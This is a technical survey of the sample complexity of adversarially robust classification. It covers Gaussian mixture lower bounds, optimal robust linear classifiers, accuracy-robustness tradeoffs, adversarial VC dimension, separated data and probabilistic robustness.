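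After one example, a typical coordinate of μ̂ has size 1/σ, which shrinks like d^(−1/4). For large enough d, an adversary with any fixed budget per coordinate can therefore erase the evidence coordinate by coordinate. The Euclidean length of μ̂ is about √d/σ, a constant multiple of the noise level σ, so without an adversary the learner can tell the classes apart by combining all coordinates.

Subtracting yμ̂ moves the true class means to ±(μ − μ̂) rather than to the origin. When n is much smaller than σ², this difference is nearly as long as μ. A classifier built from the true μ could still separate the classes, but the learner cannot, because μ − μ̂ is equally likely to point in any direction under the posterior.

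### One shift against every classifier

The adversary in this proof is weaker than the definition of robust error allows, because it shifts all positive inputs by −μ̂ and all negative inputs by +μ̂ instead of choosing a shift for each input. It can compute μ̂ from the training data and the prior without access to the classifier, so the same attack works against every algorithm trained on those data. Researchers had already observed that adversarial examples often transfer from one neural network to another, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that this Gaussian model shows the same effect.

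The bound also applies if the class means shift between training and testing, even when nobody perturbs individual inputs. The argument is the same if the means of the two classes move by −μ̂ and +μ̂, as long as each coordinate of the mean changes by at most ε.

A lower bound on robust error that holds for all classifiers cannot exceed one half, because always predicting the same label achieves that error. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether a classifier with high standard accuracy must be vulnerable on almost every input. The averaging classifier can be both accurate and vulnerable in this way. With d = 100,000, σ = d^(1/4)/2, ε = 1/4 and one training example, its standard error is 0.004% and its robust error is 99.9%.

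### The exact minimum loss

The proof counts only cases where the adversary can erase μ̂ completely, but robust classification is also difficult when the adversary can erase most of it. Bhagoji and colleagues include these cases and obtain the exact minimum expected robust error for every n.

Given the training data, the two classes are Gaussians with known means ±μ̂ and covariance τ²I. The adversary can move them towards each other by any vector z whose coordinates are at most ε in absolute value. The means are then ±(μ̂ − z), and no classifier has an error below Q(‖μ̂ − z‖₂/τ). The most damaging z cancels every coordinate of μ̂ smaller than ε in absolute value and moves the others towards zero by ε. Let r be the resulting vector μ̂ − z.

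A linear classifier with weight vector r reaches this limit. Its mean margin under attack is r·μ̂ − ε‖r‖₁, which equals ‖r‖₂², so its robust error is exactly Q(‖r‖₂/τ). No nonlinear classifier can do better, and the lowest expected robust error of any learner is

E[ Q(‖r‖₂/τ) ], where |rᵢ| = max( √(n/(σ² + n))·|vᵢ| − ε, 0 ).

Bhagoji and colleagues write the same quantity as the probability that a Gaussian vector with d + 1 coordinates falls in a certain set. One parameter of the set represents the random noise in a fresh input, and another represents the adversary. Setting the noise parameter to zero gives the bound of Schmidt and colleagues, and setting the adversary parameter to zero gives the loss without an adversary. Their text identifies the earlier bound correctly, but the caption under their drawing of the set swaps the two cases. Their formula also needs two small corrections. The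 extra coordinate must be nonnegative, or the formula doubles the loss, and τ² must include the remaining uncertainty about μ, which their proof omits.

In the worked example, now with Gaussian coordinates for μ, the posterior mean after one example has length 19.6. The adversary can remove all but 5.5 of this, and the noise level τ is 5.1, so the lowest possible robust error is about 14%. The averaging classifier has 53%. With two examples the minimum is 1.2%, compared with 7% for the averaging classifier, and with four it is 0.003%, compared with 0.03%. Omitting the uncertainty about μ would lower the one-example minimum only from 13.8% to 13.4%.

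The optimal learner does better than the averaging classifier, which keeps every coordinate, because after one example it discards about 80% of them, those whose posterior mean is below ε. The adversary can cancel whatever these coordinates contribute, so putting weight on them only helps the adversary.

This difference also explains the factor of log d between the upper and lower bounds. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their formula removes the gap, but they don't say which rate is correct. For a fixed ε, the formula gives order ε²√d/log d samples, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues has the right rate. When n is this small, a typical coordinate of μ̂ is smaller than ε by a factor of about √(log d). But enough of the d Gaussian coordinates exceed the typical size by that factor to give a reliable prediction. Plain averaging cannot benefit from these larger coordinates and needs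 order ε²√d samples.

### How large d must be

At d = 10,000, with σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and one example, the general lower bound gives no information. It requires all 10,000 coordinates of v to be below 1.27 in absolute value, which has practically zero probability. The next table shows larger values of d, with σ = d^(1/4)/2, ε = 1/4 and n = 1 throughout.

| d | Standard error, averaging | Lowest possible robust error | Lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues |
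|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 38% | 0% |
| 1 million | 0.003% | 49.6% | 0% |
| 3 million | 0.003% | 50% | 28% |
| 5 million | 0.003% | 50% | 49% |

Robust learning from one example becomes nearly impossible somewhere between 100,000 and a million dimensions. The lower bound proves this only once d reaches a few million, because it requires the largest coordinate of μ̂ to be below ε. The simplified condition n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d) allows n = 1 only once d reaches about 90 million.

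The gap also grows slowly. At d = 100 million with the same σ and ε, one example gives a standard error of 0.003%. For a robust error of 1%, the best learner needs 37 examples and the averaging classifier needs 117. The general lower bound guarantees an error near one half only up to four examples. Although √d is 10,000, the constants in σ² and ε² and the logarithm reduce the factor to 37. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with dimension, so multiplying the size of a real data set by √d would be a mistake.

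### What the result assumes

The lower bound applies to the error averaged over means μ drawn from a Gaussian prior. For every algorithm, some μ gives an error at least as large as this average, so the result is also a minimax bound. An algorithm may still do well on a particular μ. Schmidt and colleagues accept that an algorithm with suitable prior information could work for the means of real data sets and fail for most others. They mention the convolutional and pooling layers of image networks as a source of such information.

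Prior information can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the coordinates in the worked example fall into known blocks of 25, and all coordinates in a block have the same mean, much as neighboring pixels tend to be alike. The learner can then average the single training example within each block, which reduces the noise from 5 to 1. The robust error of the linear classifier falls from 53% to practically zero, so the learner needs no further examples.

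The model also makes the two classes mirror images of each other. Another reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues noted that this is the only reason one example is enough for standard accuracy, since a single input then gives information about both means. The gap remains without this symmetry. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves this for a more general Gaussian model, where the learner also fits a threshold. It uses two labeled examples instead of one for standard accuracy and gives the same lower bound for robust accuracy, of order ε²√d/log d.

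**The noise level.** The choice of σ fixes the standard sample complexity at one, which is convenient but not essential. Carmon and colleagues set σ² = √(n₀d), so that about n₀ examples give a standard error of at most one third. The averaging classifier then reaches a robust error of 0.1% with 4ε²√(n₀d) examples, and every algorithm stays near one half with fewer than ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d). Robustness therefore multiplies the requirement by about ε²√(d/n₀), if one ignores constants and logarithms. For d = 100 million and ε = 1/4, this factor is 625 when n₀ = 1 and about 60 when n₀ = 100. It drops to 1 when n₀ is about 390,000, at which point standard learning is already as demanding as robust learning. (Carmon and colleagues also show that most of the extra examples need no labels.)

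The gap also closes at low noise. If σ stays constant as d grows, the angle between one example and μ stays fixed, and that example is enough for robustness under a sufficiently small fixed budget. Schmidt and colleagues concede that the noise in real images may be much smaller than their model assumes. The √d result therefore applies to an intermediate range of noise, where each coordinate is very noisy but all the coordinates together make an example easy to classify.

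In the worked example with one training sample, the averaging classifier has a robust error of 0.02% at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.025, 1% at ε = 0.1 and 53% at ε = 0.25. A budget well below d^(−1/4) adds almost no error. When the means have coordinates ±1 and ε is 1 or more, no amount of data helps, as in the earlier example with thirty-six coordinates. The sample complexity is informative only between these limits.

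The proof uses the ℓ∞ norm only to check whether μ̂ fits within the budget, so the same argument works for other norms. In the worked example, the standard error is 0.004%, and the robust error under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is only 0.005%. But an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 25, a quarter of the length of μ. Under an ℓ2 budget of 25, the averaging classifier has a robust error of 86% with one example, 33% with two and 0.8% with four.

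For an ℓ2 budget of ε√d, the posterior mean stays within the budget until n reaches about ε²σ²/(1 − ε²), which is again of order √d, with no logarithm. Extra examples are therefore needed under the ℓ2 norm as well as the ℓ∞ norm. They become necessary when the adversary can move an input by a fixed fraction of the length of μ, which an ℓ∞ adversary can do with a small change to each coordinate.

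## How the perturbation norm and the signal strength set the rate

A classifier can have a high robust error because the attack leaves too little signal or because the learner had too few examples. In the mixture studied by Schmidt and colleagues, only the lack of data matters, since a classifier built from the true μ has almost no robust error. In other mixtures, both causes are present. One can separate them by finding the best robust classifier for a known mixture and then working out how quickly a learner approaches it.

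### The best robust classifier for a known mixture

Suppose that μ and Σ are known and the two classes are equally common. The adversary can subtract the same vector z from every positive input and add it to every negative input, which moves the class means to ±(μ − z). No classifier then has an error below

Q( √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) ),

the smallest standard error for the shifted mixture. The adversary should therefore choose the allowed z that brings the means closest together, with distance measured in units of the noise.

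Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) attains this limit. This best robust classifier is also the optimal classifier for a mixture with the closer means ±(μ − z) and no adversary.

The proof only has to show that no allowed shift reduces this classifier's margin more than z does. If some allowed z′ had w·z′ > w·z, moving z slightly towards z′ would bring the means closer together, which contradicts the choice of z. The adversary therefore subtracts exactly w·z from the margin, leaving an average margin of w·(μ − z) = wᵀΣw. By the formula for linear classifiers, the robust error is Q(√(wᵀΣw)), which equals the limit. Since the limit holds for every classifier, a neural network cannot do better on a known mixture of this kind.

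Bhagoji and colleagues derived the result using optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution to another. If the adversary can move two inputs with opposite labels to the same point, any classifier mislabels at least one of them. The share of inputs the adversary can pair this way gives a lower bound on the robust error, and for Gaussian classes the constant shift z gives the best pairing.

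For an ℓ∞ budget ε and Σ = I, the adversary's best shift again moves each coordinate of the mean toward zero by up to ε, so coordinates of size ε or less become zero. With μ = (3, 1, 0.4, 0.2) and ε = 0.5, the best robust weights are (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0), although all four coordinates help when there is no adversary.

Correlated noise complicates this rule because a coordinate with mean zero can still need a nonzero weight if it helps cancel the noise in another. In general, the best classifier uses a coordinate only if the adversary perturbs it by the full amount allowed.

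When Σ = I and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε, it shortens μ by ε without changing its direction, so the same classifier is optimal for every budget below ‖μ‖. Bhagoji and colleagues show that this happens whenever the set of allowed perturbations has the same shape as the noise.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Dan and colleagues summarize the effect of the attack in one number,

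r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)),

where z is the adversary's best shift. This adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is the distance between the class means, in units of the noise, after the adversary has moved them together. The best robust error is Q(r/2). Without an adversary, z = 0 and r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

The ordinary ratio says little about robustness. In Dan and colleagues' example of two means of length 6 under an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, it is 12 in both cases, but r is 0 for the evenly spread mean and 12 − 12/√d for the mean with one nonzero coordinate. Between these extremes, a signal spread equally over k coordinates gives r = 12(1 − √(k/d)). For d = 10,000 the budget is 0.06:

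| Coordinates with signal | Mean in each | Ordinary ratio | Adversarial ratio r | Best robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 11.88 | 1 in 700 million |
| 100 | 0.6 | 12 | 10.8 | 1 in 30 million |
| 2,500 | 0.12 | 12 | 6 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 12 | 0 | 50% |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.06 would leave r at 11.88 in all four rows.

### How quickly a learner approaches the optimum

When the learner must estimate μ and Σ, Dan and colleagues show that r also determines how fast the excess robust risk shrinks. Their estimator computes the sample mean and covariance, finds the adversary's best shift for the estimated mixture, and uses the weights that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Finding the shift is a convex optimization problem that can be solved efficiently. When Σ = I is known and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the method only has to shrink each coordinate of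 the sample mean toward zero by ε, stopping at zero.

As n grows, the excess robust risk of this estimator is at most of order exp(−r²/8)·r·d/n. It shrinks like 1/n for the same reason it does without an adversary.

The matching lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. On the worst mixture with ratio r, the excess robust risk is at least of order

exp(−r²/8) · d/(r·n).

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of r², as in the standard case. Dan and colleagues remove this factor for a learner that knows Σ. Both results require r to stay above some positive constant, because no classifier does better than guessing when r = 0.

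For a particular mean vector, the estimator can do much better than the worst case. With one informative coordinate out of 10,000 and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.06, the sampling noise in the 9,999 uninformative coordinates falls below ε after roughly 5,000 examples. The estimator then gives nearly all of those coordinates zero weight, so the learning problem is close to one-dimensional.

### The reduction to standard classification

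Dan and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that robust classification is at least as hard as standard classification with the same ratio r. Let f be any classifier, μ the true mean, and μ′ = μ − z the mean after the adversary's best shift.

The robust error of f under μ is at least its standard error under μ′, because the adversary can always apply the shift. Both errors have the same minimum, Q(r/2), so the excess robust risk of f under μ is at least its excess standard risk under μ′.

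Every standard problem with ratio r arises in this way. Given μ′, let z be the allowed vector that maximizes μ′ᵀΣ⁻¹z, and set μ = μ′ + z. The adversary's best shift for this μ is z, which turns μ back into μ′. With Σ = I and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, adding z moves every nonzero coordinate of μ′ away from zero by ε, and the adversary moves it back. The lower bound of Li and colleagues for standard classification therefore also applies to adversarial classification.

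The written proof has a gap because it holds f fixed, while a learner's classifier depends on its training data, which have mean μ in the robust problem but μ′ in the standard one. For Σ = I and an ℓ∞ budget, one can close the gap by considering only means μ′ whose coordinates are all positive. Adding yε to every coordinate of each input from the standard problem then produces valid training data for the robust problem, so a robust learner would also solve the standard problem. When n is large, this restriction does not weaken the standard bound, because the difficulty is in distinguishing means that are very close together.

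For other norms, the theorem holds because the worst case ranges over all covariances. Some covariances have so much noise that the perturbation budget hardly matters, which makes the robust problem almost the same as the standard one.

### Why the sample mean is not enough

The averaging classifier used for the √d result converges to sign(μ·x), which still gives weight to coordinates that an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget can erase.

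In the 50-dimensional simulation of Dan and colleagues, the first coordinate of μ is 0.6, 1.1 or 2.1, and the other 49 are 0.1, exactly the size of the ℓ∞ budget. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate. The formula for linear classifiers gives the exact level at which the error of the averaging classifier settles:

| First coordinate of μ | r | Best robust error | Robust error of averaging, n → ∞ |
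|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| 1.1 | 2 | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| 2.1 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

(Dan and colleagues label these cases 0.5, 1 and 2, which is half of r by their own definition.)

In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging is good enough for a target robust error of 1%, even though it never reaches the optimum. With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and Gaussian coordinates for μ, the limit of the averaging classifier has a typical robust error of Q(16.0) and the best possible is Q(16.2), both of which are practically zero.

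### What it means to need more data

For large n, robust and standard learning have the same minimax rate at the same r. On a given mixture, their rates differ because the attack lowers r. In the slides for their conference talk, *Optimal Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) give this as the reason robust classification requires more data.

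Leaving aside factors polynomial in r, the robust rate exceeds the standard rate by a factor of

exp( ½[μᵀΣ⁻¹μ − (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)] ).

The logarithm of this factor has the wrong sign in both the preprint and the published paper, which would wrongly imply that robust learning is faster. The final expression in the preprint's appendix is correct. For an ℓ2 budget and Σ = I, it is exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2).

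This factor is bounded when ε‖μ‖ is bounded, polynomial in d when ε‖μ‖ is of order log d, and exponential in d when ε‖μ‖ is of order d. In the exponential case, ‖μ‖ must be at least of order √d, so the best standard error is exponentially small in d. The large factor is then a comparison between the robust problem and a standard error too small to measure.

How much more data robustness requires therefore depends on what the learner is asked to achieve. Take Σ = I, d = 10,000, a mean of length 4 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The best standard error is 0.003% and the best robust error is 0.13%. For the averaging classifier, which does converge to the optimum under this norm, the required numbers of examples are approximately:

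| Goal | Standard | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1% | 320 | 1,400 | 4.4 |
| Error of 0.1% | 930 | impossible | – |
| Excess risk of one in a million | 170,000 | 5.5 million | 33 |
| Excess risk of 1% of the best possible error | 530,000 | 410,000 | 0.8 |

The ratio of 33 equals exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). It disappears when one measures excess risk relative to the best possible error, because the attack raises both quantities by nearly the same factor. By that measure, the robust problem needs slightly fewer examples.

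The disagreement is far greater in the worked example of Schmidt and colleagues' setting, with d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and every coordinate of μ equal to ±1. The ordinary ratio is 40 and r is 30. The rates imply that robust learning needs about 10³⁸ times as many examples to reach the same absolute excess risk. But four examples already bring the robust error down to 0.03%, so this factor describes differences between errors that are all practically zero.

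The √d result comes from noise in the estimated weights, which an ℓ∞ adversary exploits in every coordinate at once, and not from the fall in r. Let d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4, with Gaussian coordinates for μ. The attack lowers the signal-to-noise ratio r from 400 to about 325. In a standard mixture with r = 325, one example gives an error of 0.4%. The robust problem has the same r, but even the best learner needs 37 examples to reach 1%. The minimax rates do not include this effect because they hold only for large n, when little of the noise is left.

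*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that order d/α² examples are enough to learn a class of classifiers of VC dimension d with excess robust error α, on any distribution and for any set of perturbations known to the learner. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class, and it equals d for halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions. Standard agnostic learning needs the same order of examples on its hardest distributions, so robustness does not increase the order of examples needed in the worst case. This result is compatible with a √d gap on one particular mixture, where standard learning is unusually easy.

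The benchmark for "excess" error can vary. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Dohmatob's 2024 bounds for linear classifiers measure it against the best robust linear classifier rather than the best standard error. Measured against the best standard error, the excess would include error from the attack that no amount of data can remove.

### What robustness costs in standard accuracy

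The best robust classifier can have a higher standard error than the best standard classifier even when the distribution is known exactly, so more data cannot remove this trade-off.

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, determine when the tradeoff occurs under an ℓ∞ budget ε with equally common classes. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the classifiers with the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy coincide only when all nonzero coordinates of μ have the same absolute value and it exceeds ε. Otherwise, using the robust classifier lowers standard accuracy by an amount of order ε² for small ε, because the attack changes the optimal weights in proportion to ε and the standard error is flat to first order around its minimum.

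Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the loss can be negligible in practice, but the constant in front of ε² can grow with the dimension. In the 50-dimensional simulation with a first coordinate of 1.1, ε² is only 0.01, but the best robust classifier has a standard error of 13.6%, compared with 9.6% for the ordinary optimum, because it discards 49 slightly informative coordinates.

Under an ℓ2 budget with Σ = I, equally common classes involve no trade-off, since the attack does not change the direction of μ. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that unequal classes do. Let π be the probability of the positive class. The best robust classifier predicts +1 when

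x·μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

This is again the ordinary optimum for a mixture with a shorter mean. With the means closer together, each input gives weaker evidence about its class, so the classifier should rely more on how common each class is, which moves the threshold towards the rarer class.

The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. Its proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a halfspace gains the least probability, among all regions equally probable under a spherical Gaussian, when extended by ε in every direction. An ℓ2 attack extends the region where a classifier errs in the same way. Dobriban and colleagues use this to replace any classifier with a linear one whose standard and robust errors are no higher.

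They illustrate the trade-off with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. Their formulas give these errors:

| Classifier | Threshold on x·μ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best robust | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict −1 | none | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the best standard classifier does worse than a rule that ignores the input. The best robust classifier does only slightly better than that rule. Its threshold lies beyond the mean of the positive class, so it mislabels 65% of positive inputs even without an attack. A low overall robust error can therefore hide poor performance on the rarer class.

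Class imbalance normally makes standard classification easier, because guessing the common class is right more often. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that a slight imbalance can nevertheless raise the standard error of the best robust classifier. When the noise is independent and the mean's coordinates are equal in size, this happens once the perturbation budget ε exceeds half that size. For a single coordinate with mean 1, unit noise and ε = 0.7, changing the class proportions from 50:50 to 40:60 lowers the best standard error from 15.9% to 15.4%, but raises the best robust classifier's standard error from 15.9% to 17.7%.

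With three classes, minimizing robust error can require never predicting one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussians along a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each outer class, and find that a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error than the classifier that is optimal without an adversary. To predict the middle class, a classifier needs a region between two boundaries. If this region is less than 2ε wide, the adversary can push every input out of it, so the region doesn't reduce robust error on the middle class and adds errors on the outer classes. As the middle class becomes more common, the optimal width of the region therefore jumps from zero to more than 2ε.

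## Whether the gap survives when the assumptions change

The √d gap between robust and standard learning applies to one family of overlapping Gaussian classes and assumes an adversary who finds the worst perturbation of every input. It doesn't account for computing time. The gap disappears if we compare the hardest distributions for each problem. On some data whose classes do not overlap, it grows to a factor of d, but it disappears if the classifier only has to withstand most perturbations.

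### Any distribution

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning +1 and −1 to the points, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Halfspaces in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points. In d dimensions, halfspaces with an offset have VC dimension d + 1. When the data may follow any distribution, the upper and lower bounds on sample complexity are both linear in the VC dimension, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts.

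Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) extend the definition to robust learning in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", is the usual framework for learning under any distribution.) They treat a classifier under attack as a rule with three outputs. The rule returns +1 or −1 where no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label, and everywhere else it returns a third value that always counts as wrong. Each classifier then produces a pattern of errors on n labeled examples. The adversarial VC dimension D is the largest n for which the classifiers can produce all 2ⁿ patterns on some set of n labeled examples.

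The learner can pick the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on the training data. Cullina and colleagues prove that its excess robust risk, compared with the best robust classifier in the class, is at most α with probability 1 − δ after order

(D log(D/α) + log(1/δ))/α²

examples. For halfspaces they show that D = d + 1 under every ℓp budget with p ≥ 1, the same as without an adversary. This answered a question that Schmidt and colleagues had raised.

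The proof uses the formula for attacks on linear classifiers. When the weights are scaled so that ‖w‖∗ = 1, the margin y(w·x − t) is the signed distance from x to the boundary in the adversary's norm, and the classifier is robustly correct when this distance exceeds ε. For n fixed examples, the list of distances depends linearly on w and t, which together contain d + 1 numbers, so these lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. The adversary subtracts ε from every entry.

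If n is larger than d + 1, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to the whole subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero. The inner product of v with a shifted list is −ε times that sum, so it is at most zero. A list with the same signs as v would have a positive inner product with v, so no halfspace produces that pattern of errors. With ε = 0, the same argument bounds the ordinary VC dimension.

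An adversary with an unlimited budget in k directions lowers the adversarial VC dimension of linear classifiers to d + 1 − k, because a useful classifier has to ignore those directions and so has fewer weights to learn. For other classes, an adversary can raise the dimension. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers that label one point of the integer grid +1 and all other points −1. This class has VC dimension 1, but its adversarial VC dimension is at least d when the adversary can change every coordinate by 1.

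Robust and standard learning of halfspaces both need on the order of d/α² examples on their hardest distributions, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound for standard learning also applies to robust learning because one can place the points of a hard standard problem so far apart that the allowed perturbations make no difference.

This bound, like Hanneke and Shaeiri's, is too coarse to show the √d gap. With d = 10,000 and α = 1%, d/α² is 100 million, far more examples than either kind of learning needs in the worked example.

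### Classes that do not overlap

The classes in a Gaussian mixture always overlap, and an attack raises the smallest possible error. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) instead study data on which some linear classifier has zero robust error. They argue that separated classes are common in tasks where people want robustness.

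Standard learning can require very few samples on such data. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by its margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the best separating hyperplane to the nearest input. The maximum-margin classifier (a support vector machine) has an expected standard error of at most order ρ²/n in any dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct distributions with constant ρ on which the expected robust error is at least order d/n.

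Their construction consists of d parallel line segments and is simplest under an ℓ∞ budget. The i-th segment starts on the i-th coordinate axis, at distance 4.5ε√d from the origin, and all d coordinates increase together by 4.5ε along it. Inputs on the lower part of each segment have label −1, and those on the upper part have label +1. An empty gap separates the two parts, and every coordinate rises by 2ε across it. The gap is near the middle of each segment, but its position varies slightly between segments.

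To be accurate, a classifier's boundary only has to cross each segment somewhere inside the gap. The gaps nearly line up, so comparing the sum of the coordinates with a fixed threshold is enough. To be robust, the boundary must cross every segment exactly at the midpoint of its gap, because the adversary can shift all coordinates by ε, which moves an input along its segment by half the length of the gap. The d midpoints determine a single hyperplane, and the learner has to locate each of them.

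With n examples, about n/d fall on each segment. The learner can only place the gap somewhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the gap's midpoint is uncertain by about d/n of the segment's length. If the boundary crosses a segment some distance from the right place, the adversary succeeds on a stretch of inputs of that length. Suppose the gaps' positions vary independently over a range of 1/√d of a segment's length. Once n is large enough to locate the gaps more precisely than that, the lowest expected robust error is about d/(2n).

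Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their theorem for every learning algorithm and every ℓp norm with p > 1, but their proof covers only algorithms that return linear classifiers. In the ℓ∞ version just described, nonlinear classifiers do no better. If two positions of a gap both fit the training data, they require opposite labels for robustness at every point between their midpoints, so any classifier is wrong there for one of the two positions.

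The factor of d applies only to small errors. For d = 10,000, thresholding the sum of the coordinates gives zero standard classification error and about 0.45% robust error without any training data. The learner needs roughly a million examples to improve on that robust error, and 10 million to reach 0.05%. In the general proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the positions vary only by an amount of order 1/d³, so the bound applies only when n is of order d⁴.

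This gap has a different cause from the difference in rates that Dan and colleagues found for Gaussian mixtures. That difference depends on the attack raising the best possible error, but on the line segments the best standard and robust errors are both zero. Moving two Gaussians farther apart does not reproduce the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate that when the Gaussians are so far apart that n examples look separated, Dan and colleagues' lower bound drops to order d/n².

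### Separation beyond the budget

The line segments are difficult because the attack can leave no gap between the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a version of the perceptron, a linear classification algorithm, learns robustly at a rate that does not depend on d if some hyperplane through the origin stays at Euclidean distance at least γ from every input even after the worst perturbation.

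The algorithm starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples in order. For each one, it computes the worst perturbed input z under the current weights. If the classifier mislabels z, the algorithm adds yz to w.

Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane, and let R be the largest Euclidean length of a perturbed input. Each update increases w·u by at least γ. It increases the squared length of w by at most R², because the algorithm updates w only when w·yz is zero or negative. After k updates, the length of w is therefore at least kγ and at most R√k, so k ≤ (R/γ)².

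This limits the number of mistakes on a training sequence of any length. If the learner stops after a random number of examples, the next example in the sequence is a fresh input, so the expected robust error is at most

(R/γ)²/(n + 1).

With R = 20γ, about 40,000 examples guarantee an error of 1% in any number of dimensions. This ratio is hard to maintain under an ℓ∞ budget, because an attack can move an input by a Euclidean distance of ε√d. That distance counts towards R, so γ has to grow with √d to keep the ratio fixed.

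These results are consistent with that of Cullina and colleagues, because an adversary can make an easy distribution as hard as the hardest ones without making the hardest ones harder. On separated data, the VC dimension guarantees an error of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, with or without an adversary. A large margin lets standard learning do better than this guarantee. Robust learning does better only if enough of the margin is left after the attack, roughly when γ exceeds R/√d. On the line segments, the margin is large before the attack and zero after it, so the error of standard learning improves to order 1/n while that of robust learning stays at order d/n.

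### Robustness to most perturbations

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement than robustness to every perturbation, as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance. An input counts as wrong only if more than a small fraction τ of the allowed perturbations fool the classifier.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers the margin of a linear classifier with weights w by ε‖w‖₁. If each coordinate of the perturbation is instead drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel, and the margin moves by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3. When the d weights have similar sizes, this standard deviation is smaller than the worst-case drop by a factor of order √d.

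In the worked example with d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and one training example, the averaging classifier has these errors:

| Perturbations the classifier must withstand | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| All but 1% | 0.006% |
| All but one in a million | 0.008% |
| All | 53% |

One example is therefore enough for probabilistic robustness, just as it is for standard accuracy. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, this holds unless τ is exponentially small in √d. The gap on the line segments also disappears, because the rule that thresholds the sum of the coordinates needs no training data and is robust to nearly all random perturbations.

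Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable goal when perturbations come from sensor noise or other accidents. It gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare perturbations that work. The classifier in the table, for example, withstands all but one in a million perturbations but still fails on half of its inputs under a deliberate attack.

### Arbitrary labels and limited computing time

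Under Gaussian marginals, every halfspace is fairly robust, because its boundary volume at radius r is at most about 0.8r. A learner with unlimited computing time can take on the order of d/α² examples, as in standard agnostic learning, and pick the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on them. It needs no further examples to get this robustness. Lange and Vasilyan draw the same conclusion from earlier work, which found essentially no statistical difference between robust and standard learning on arbitrary distributions, and write that any remaining gap must be computational.

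The difficulty is finding a good halfspace quickly. The fastest known general method, polynomial regression, takes time and samples of order d^(1/α²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. As noted earlier, the sign of the fitted polynomial may not be robust. Lange and Vasilyan give an algorithm with the same running time that produces a classifier whose error is at most that of the best halfspace plus order α, and whose boundary volume is of order r + α. Their guarantee covers Gaussian inputs and a wider family of log-concave distributions with light tails.

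Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm first makes the classifier robust to most perturbations and then to all of them. It fits a polynomial under constraints that limit how often random noise changes the output. Turning the polynomial into a classifier requires a threshold, and a single threshold may not give both low error and low noise sensitivity. They therefore divide the input space into four slabs along a random direction and use a different threshold in each.

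The last step handles the rare points that an attacker could still use. For each input, the algorithm estimates how often random noise changes the label and flips the label if this happens too often. Suppose most random perturbations of x leave its label unchanged, but a nearby point z has the other label. Because x and z are close, most perturbations of z also land on points labeled like x. The algorithm therefore flips z's label, and the attacker can no longer use z.

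This correction works for halfspaces but can destroy more complicated classifiers. Lange and colleagues give the example of a thin band between two parallel hyperplanes. Random noise moves almost every point in the band outside it, so the correction would erase the whole band.

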